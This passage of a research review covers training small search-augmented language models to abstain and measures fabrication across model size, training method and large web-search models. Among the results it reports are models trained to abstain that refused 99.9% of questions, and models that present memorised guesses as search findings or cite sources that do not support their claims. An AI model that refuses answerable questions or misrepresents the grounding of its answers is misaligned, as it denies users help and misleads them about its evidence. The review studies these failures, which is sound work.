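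Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in two ways. One version began reinforcement learning directly. The other had a "cold start": it first learned from 5,000 successful search trajectories written by a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. They tested both versions on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

Without the cold start, fixed rewards failed. A reward of only 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions, although abstaining should raise its expected reward only when its chance of being right is below 5%. GRPO's rescaling is a likely reason, because a model that hasn't yet learned to search well produces many groups with no right answer. With the adjusted reward and a courage factor of 0.2, the same starting model got 45.9% right, abstained on 24.6% and got 29.5% wrong. With no reward for abstaining, it got 49.3% right and 49.0% wrong.

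Fixed rewards were workable after a cold start:

| Reward for abstaining, after a cold start | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Adjusted, courage factor 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Adjusted, courage factor 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| Adjusted, courage factor 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

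With a courage factor of 0.2, the adjusted reward led to a share of right answers about four points higher than a fixed reward of 0.2 did, with almost the same share of wrong answers. The advantage shrinks when models abstain more. With a courage factor of 0.5, the share of right answers was 1.5 points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.4, but the share of wrong answers was also 1.7 points higher.

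At a courage factor of 0.2, the cold-started model abstained on 34.1% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but on only 13.7% in MuSiQue, the hardest set, where it got 46.8% wrong. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose slightly on the other two sets. The model without a cold start, by contrast, abstained most on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the two models differed, but the cold-started model's abstentions were a poor guide to which kinds of questions it was likely to get wrong.

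In one of their trajectories, the model nearly gave a fabricated answer before abstaining. The question required the total length in miles of the highways in a Chinese city, which the model identified as Nanjing. A passage gave only a density, 3.38 kilometres of highway per hundred square kilometres. The model wrote that Nanjing had 338 kilometres of highways, or about 210 miles, and began to treat this as its answer. It then noted that the passage gave no total length and answered "not enough information".

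### Unanswerable questions as training data

Zhang and colleagues added questions without answers to the training data instead of designing a new reward. They used an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, and the results depended heavily on the starting model.

| Unanswerable share of training questions | Abstained, no cold start | Abstained, after a cold start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
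| 20% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 1.8% |

With 30% unanswerable questions, the model without a cold start abstained on more than half of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The cold-started model hardly changed. It had learned only from successful trajectories, so it may have abstained too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce abstaining. The 3B BAPO model without the 5% floor had the same problem.

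Small models can learn to recognise missing information when the task is clear enough. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a sentence containing a necessary number from school mathematics problems. They rewarded models for noticing the gap, and the reward shrank with each turn of delay. They then supplied the missing sentence and rewarded a correct solution. They penalised models for asking for information when a problem was complete. A 1.5B model's detection rate rose from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share of incomplete problems it went on to solve rose from 1.8% to 61.6%.

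So small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to stop. But these problems are much easier to judge than a failed search, because the model is given the whole problem and half of the training problems had the same kind of gap. When a search finds nothing, the model has to decide whether the fact is missing from the collection or whether a better query would find it.

### Estimating uncertainty afterwards

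Developers can also leave the model as it is and withhold answers that look unreliable. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this with a method they call R2C. The model first answers the question normally. A program then returns to a random point in the trajectory and has the model either reword a query, treat the retrieved passages as unhelpful and search again, or check its final answer against a summary of the evidence. The model continues from there to a new answer. After ten such runs, the confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original.

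They tested R2C on 500 questions from each of three test sets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and test set | Repeating the question ten times | R2C |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, PopQA | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Search-R1, MuSiQue | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| ReSearch, PopQA | 0.82 | 0.86 |
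| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ReSearch, MuSiQue | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The scores are good enough to indicate when a model trained only to answer is uncertain, even if it never writes "I don't know".

The abstention results are less impressive on hard questions. When R2C withheld low-confidence answers from Search-R1 on MuSiQue, 84.4% of its decisions to answer or abstain were correct. But Search-R1 got only 16.0% of those questions right by exact match, so always abstaining would have been correct 84.0% of the time. On HotpotQA, R2C made the correct decision 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always abstaining.

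Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of this approach. They discarded the 20% of a 7B model's answers in which it had the least confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave its words. Precision rose from about 40% to 45.8%, but accuracy fell to 36.7%. Accuracy was bound to fall, since discarding answers can't produce new right ones. The comparison with BAPO is also uneven, because the starting accuracy of about 40% suggests they used a model without search training. Discarding answers from their GRPO model would have been a fairer test.

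A trained model abstains without extra computation, but it must be retrained to change how cautious it is. With R2C, a developer can change the confidence threshold at any time, but every question requires several more runs. Soudani and colleagues report that R2C needs only about three runs to match what older methods achieve with ten.

Agreement between runs can also mislead, because a model that recalls the same wrong date in every run, such as 1978 in the film comparison, will look confident.

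### Why the remaining answers can still be ungrounded

A model that abstains more gives fewer wrong answers, but its remaining answers can be as poorly supported as before. BAPO's reward and R2C's evaluation both compare answers with reference answers, not with the retrieved passages.

BAPO can reward a lucky guess more than an abstention. Suppose a model attempts the Louisiana Purchase question five times and never retrieves anything that names the city. It abstains four times and once answers "Paris" from memory. Because the group contains a right answer, the abstentions get no reward. The guess gets an advantage of 2 and each abstention gets −0.5. Giving every abstention a reward of 0.5 would produce the same advantages after rescaling.

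Huang and colleagues report fabrication rates for Search-R1 of 7.57% for right answers and 24.14% for wrong ones. If these rates also applied to the 7B models that Liu and colleagues trained, and abstaining didn't change them, the remaining answers might improve only a little.

| | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 370 | 361 |
| Wrong answers | 355 | 260 |
| Expected fabrications | 114 | 90 |
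| Fabrication rate among answered questions | 15.7% | 14.5% |

Users would see about a fifth fewer fabrications in total, but the rate among answered questions would fall by only about one percentage point. The effect could be larger if the model mostly abstains when its searches fail, since it would otherwise have to invent something. It could be smaller if the model mostly abstains when it has conflicting passages and would have given a wrong but grounded answer.

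Neither group measured whether the passages supported the answers their models gave when they did not abstain. Zhang and colleagues came closer to training for this, because they also rewarded the model for citing passages that contain the facts needed for the answer, and gave this reward more weight than the reward for the answer itself. But their published test results cover only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

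## Comparisons across model size, starting model and supervised training

A larger search model usually answers more questions correctly, but that doesn't show it fabricates less. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train small and large models in the same way and check what both wrote against the passages they retrieved. The published experiments include only a few pairs trained in the same way, and none of these pairs has a fabrication rate for both sizes.

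### Pairs that differ mainly in size

Huang and colleagues trained each of their models at 3B and 7B but report fabrication rates only for 3B. Their results can still be used to estimate roughly how much higher accuracy alone would reduce fabrication. Search-R1's average exact match was 4.3 points higher at 7B than at 3B. If the share of right answers rose by the same amount, and the judge still found fabrication in 7.57% of right answers and 24.14% of wrong ones, the overall rate would fall from 16.1% to about 15.4%. It would fall further only if the 7B model fabricated less often in its right answers, its wrong answers or both.

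Results for different model sizes were closest in Cheng and colleagues' test with altered passages, where Search-R1 kept its original answer 4.9% of the time at 3B and 4.6% at 7B. However, the test covers only questions where the search had found the answer.

The other pairs are less informative. DeSA's 7B version scores higher than its 3B version on information-think faithfulness but lower on the other two faithfulness scores. In the HiPRAG experiments without a bonus for good steps, a 3B model was wrong in 47.5% of the steps where it did not search, and a 7B model in 43.3%. Those two runs may differ in more than size, and the measure does not cover grounding.

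None of these differences is large compared with the effect of training. At 3B, Search-G1 had 5.0% unsupported right answers and Search-R1 had 17.2%.

There is also reason to expect model size to have opposing effects. Huang and colleagues list the accuracy of untrained models that answer without searching, which averages 13.4% at 3B and 18.1% at 7B, and is 28.8% and 40.8% on TriviaQA. A larger model guesses correctly more often, so it should state fewer falsehoods, but an outcome reward will also reinforce its guessing more often. A correct guess presented as a search result is still fabrication, so the number of wrong answers could fall with size while the fabrication rate stayed the same.

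Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, cite earlier work for the premise that small models hallucinate more than large ones. Their own experiments all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they add no evidence about size. In their method, the model answers from memory before searching, writes down the facts behind its answer, searches for each of them and then reconsiders. In their example, a model guesses that the footballer Luka Modrić plays in Spain's La Liga and writes that his club, AC Milan, competes there. The guess is wrong, but a search for AC Milan can find the right league.

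On 500 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, this method averaged 20.2% exact match without any training. Retrieving passages once, with the question as the query, gave 17.3%. Search-o1, in which the untrained model alternates between reasoning and searching, gave 12.3%. Prompting alone therefore doesn't make a 7B model search well in several steps.

### Base and instruct versions

Developers also choose between a base model and an instruct model of the same size. Huang and colleagues trained both versions of the 3B model with each of four methods. The table shows average exact match over the seven test sets.

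| Method | 3B instruct | 3B base | 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| IKEA | 37.5% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| AutoRefine | 36.9% | 38.6% | 42.5% |
| SOAR | 39.7% | 41.4% | 44.8% |

The base version scored higher than the instruct version in every comparison, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. In the original Search-R1 experiments, the 3B instruct model was about two points ahead of the base. A format reward probably explains the reversal, since Jin, Yoon and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of 3B base models by seven to nine points and had little effect on instruct models.

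The 3B SOAR model also matches the 7B Search-R1 model, so at these sizes changing the method can improve accuracy as much as adding four billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues don't give fabrication rates for the instruct versions. The nearest evidence comes from ReSearch, whose 7B base and instruct models were within two points of each other on information-think faithfulness. This single comparison doesn't suggest that the choice between base and instruct matters much for how a model uses its passages.

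### Right answers with flawed steps

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, examined 10,734 written solutions from three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (school science) and HotpotQA. Three commercial language models scored each reasoning step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani called a solution flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8, and counted how many solutions with a correct answer were flawed.

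| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.8% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |
| ARC | 61.4% | 47.0% | 45.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |

These rates are far above the 7.57% to 23.1% of right answers that other groups found unsupported in Search-R1, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Advani's models had no search engine, and the judges scored whether each step was correct. In one example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, reaching the right answer through two errors. The solution is flawed, but the model hasn't invented a fact. If a model recalls that the Louisiana Purchase was signed in Paris but falsely credits a search, the step would still count as correct.

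Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Among those from the ordinary solutions, 60.3% were calculation errors, a category that includes misapplied facts, and 25.2% contained made-up information. Advani doesn't break these figures down by test set, so the share with made-up information may be higher on HotpotQA.

The cut-off is also stricter for short solutions, so a single invented fact can make a short solution count as flawed when a longer one would pass. A solution with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while one with one wrong step out of five averages exactly 0.8 and passes.

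The judges agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps), but Advani doesn't report comparing their scores with a person's.

Giving the models correct background text improved their reasoning, mostly on HotpotQA. Advani reports the gain as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, and about zero on ARC. The models didn't have to find the right passages themselves, so these results are closer to a best case than to what a search model would achieve.

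Made-up information accounted for 25.2% of flawed steps when the models did not have the text and 29.7% when they did. Advani describes this as an increase in hallucination, but the total number of flawed steps probably fell. If it fell by more than about 15%, the number of steps with made-up information fell too.

Telling the models to criticise their reasoning or verify each step made the reasoning worse in 78% of the conditions Advani tested, though the average effect was small (d ≈ −0.15). Advani suggests that models of this size write text that resembles checking and add new errors as they do so.

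The three models' results differ a lot even though the models are about the same size. Because their sizes are so similar, the results can't show that small models reason worse than large ones. Qwen2.5, the family most small search models start from, did worst, although Advani suspects that its longer solutions give it more chances to make mistakes.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

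Most small search models go straight into reinforcement learning. The alternative is to begin with a cold start, or supervised training on worked examples.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, concluded that supervised training and reinforcement learning together make a model more factual, and that either one alone makes it less factual. They compared 12 pairs of models, which *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* later discussed. Each pair consists of a reasoning model and a related model without the reasoning training. Both answered factual questions from memory, and a language model judged whether the answers were right. The table shows nine of the pairs, with the comparison model's accuracy before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

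| Training | Comparison model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement | GLM-4-9B | 48.2% → 50.6% | 3.5% → 4.5% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | GLM-4-32B-Base | 68.1% → 70.8% | 8.4% → 9.0% |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base | 45.4% → 15.5% | 4.9% → 1.8% |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5% → 34.4% | 5.3% → 5.9% |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.1% → 58.5% | 9.7% → 5.9% |
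| Supervised only | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% → 47.2% | 7.2% → 3.9% |
| Supervised only | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3% → 58.6% | 5.1% → 5.2% |
| Supervised only | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.1% → 63.0% | 9.7% → 7.4% |
| Supervised only | Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1% → 75.2% | 21.9% → 16.9% |

On TriviaQA, the smaller models lost more points than the larger ones. With reinforcement learning alone, the two 7B models lost 30 and 20 points, and the 32B model lost about 6. With supervised training alone, the 8B model lost 16 points and the 70B model gained one. This pattern did not hold on SimpleQA, where the 70B model lost more points than the 8B model.

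The evidence for combining the two kinds of training is weaker than the evidence against using only one. Yao and colleagues made four comparisons involving models with the full training, but they compared only GLM-4-32B with the base model it came from. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the finished model with its reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of reasoning, not training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and the 9B GLM model each with a related model that had received other training of its own.

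They also trace some of the damage to models sometimes repeating the same faulty idea in different words or giving an answer that doesn't match their reasoning. They found the mismatch mainly in models trained with reinforcement learning alone, which they say learn the format of reasoning without its connection to the answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Search-R1 model trained with a format reward. Yao and colleagues add that in models with only one kind of training, word probabilities and internal activations became worse indicators of uncertainty. This could make it harder for these models to learn when to abstain.

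Still, these reasoning models learned mostly from mathematics, logic and code, and they answered without a search engine. Search models train on factual questions and can read retrieved passages, so their losses may be smaller or absent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same 7B model with and without a cold start. With no reward for abstaining, the cold start raised the share of right answers from 49.3% to 55.2%. This agrees with Yao and colleagues, although the cold-started model also had more training in total. Unlike the other version, it barely learned to abstain. Nobody checked either version's answers against the passages.

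Cold-start examples may also encourage fabrication. Sengupta and Wang cite work by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning copy its style but not its factual accuracy. A search model trained this way could write reasoning that looks like a careful reading of the passages but contains invented facts.

### Models below 1 billion parameters

The smallest models seemed to need supervised training. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study by Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, who found that reinforcement learning alone was too unstable to teach models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to search. Those models learned only when they also imitated a larger teacher model, a method called distillation.

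Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B without a teacher model, and its exact-match score still nearly quadrupled in their best run. So distillation during search training isn't always necessary at this size. However, Qwen3.5-0.8B had already been trained beyond plain text prediction, and they note that no primary source documents how Alibaba produced the small versions of Qwen3.5. The model may have learned from a larger one before their search training began.

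They also chose the prompt with unusual care. Replacing a long instruction with a minimal one multiplied the untrained model's exact-match score by 6.6, and picking the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about another 1.7, for a combined factor of about 11.

This matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Early in training, about 4.6% of the model's attempts matched the reference exactly. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that a group of five contains at least one right answer is

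$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^5 = 0.21$$

With a success rate 11 times lower, only about 2% of groups would teach the model anything under an exact-match reward. A teacher's examples, a better prompt and partial credit for near misses can each give training something to reinforce.

A 0.8B model has little memorized knowledge to rely on. In seven of the nine runs by Jayadas and colleagues, checkpoints that searched more were also more accurate. But they used no judge to assess the reasoning, so the fabrication rate of a search model this small is unknown.

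### Large models with web search

If small size were the main cause of fabrication, the largest commercial models should rarely fabricate when they can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

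For subjects other than programming, a judging program split the answers into separate claims. It looked up the cited sources, read them in full where it could, and checked whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. This is close to a test of grounding, although the judging program could also gather evidence that the model had never read.

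One of their examples shows why reading the cited source matters. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the right paper. But under that paper's criteria, the answers to the questions must not change over time.

Without web search, the more capable models in each family hallucinated less. Average rates were 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, they were 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, and the models may also differ in training. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues, in which larger models did not always do better on questions that a model should decline to answer.

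Two of the models also ran with web search.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Source missing or misdescribed, research questions | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Source doesn't support the claim, research questions | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

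Search nearly eliminated invented sources but did much less to ensure that real sources supported what the models wrote. Even with search, the sources didn't support half of GPT-5.2's claims about research. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have written about papers they hadn't read in full.

Search also didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 35.6% with search and 33.5% without it, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search than without.

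The judge makes errors. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with the consensus of two human readers 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Even if every disagreement were a case of the judge calling a supported claim unsupported, Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims on research questions would still be about 17%.

A hallucination rate of 30% can't be compared directly with Search-R1's fabrication rate of 16%, because Fan and colleagues counted claims in long answers to difficult questions, while Huang and colleagues counted whole attempts at short questions. If every answer contained five claims, each with an independent 30% chance of being hallucinated, 83% of answers would contain at least one hallucination. The large models aren't necessarily worse than a 3B model, but their size and web access haven't eliminated hallucination. These results date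 from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

In a separate test without long answers, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers that were either obscure or made up. The models often declined to answer about the made-up items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen traces of an obscure item, and that this is enough to prompt a guess. Partial information can likewise prompt small search models to guess about a film like *Winds of the Pampas*, when the passages contain related names but not the fact asked for.

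### Large models that already know the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how much large models rely on searching. It tested 11 models as search agents with tools for searching, reading whole web pages and running code. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the researchers first removed the tools and gave the models questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% correctly from memory.

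They then restored the search tool but deleted every document that supported the answers. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell to 8.0%, far below its score with no tools, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. So when their searches failed, the models didn't simply give the answers they would have given without tools. They may have abstained or chosen a wrong answer from the pages they found. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these outcomes, and only some of them would involve fabrication.

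Their search records are more like those of small models. More than half of the queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from earlier results. When useful evidence appeared, four of the models used it in their reasoning only 25% to 32% of the time.

To keep models from answering from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved a similar number of questions from both sets in about the same time. DeepSeek v3.2 moved from the bottom of the ranking on BrowseComp to the top on the new questions. The agents ran without the summaries of earlier rounds that many commercial products use, so the absolute scores may be somewhat low.

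Evaluations of small search models have the same weakness. The test questions are older than the models, so the models can answer many of them from memory. Questions about recent events, with an up-to-date text collection, would prevent most answers from memory and show more clearly how the models use the text they retrieve.
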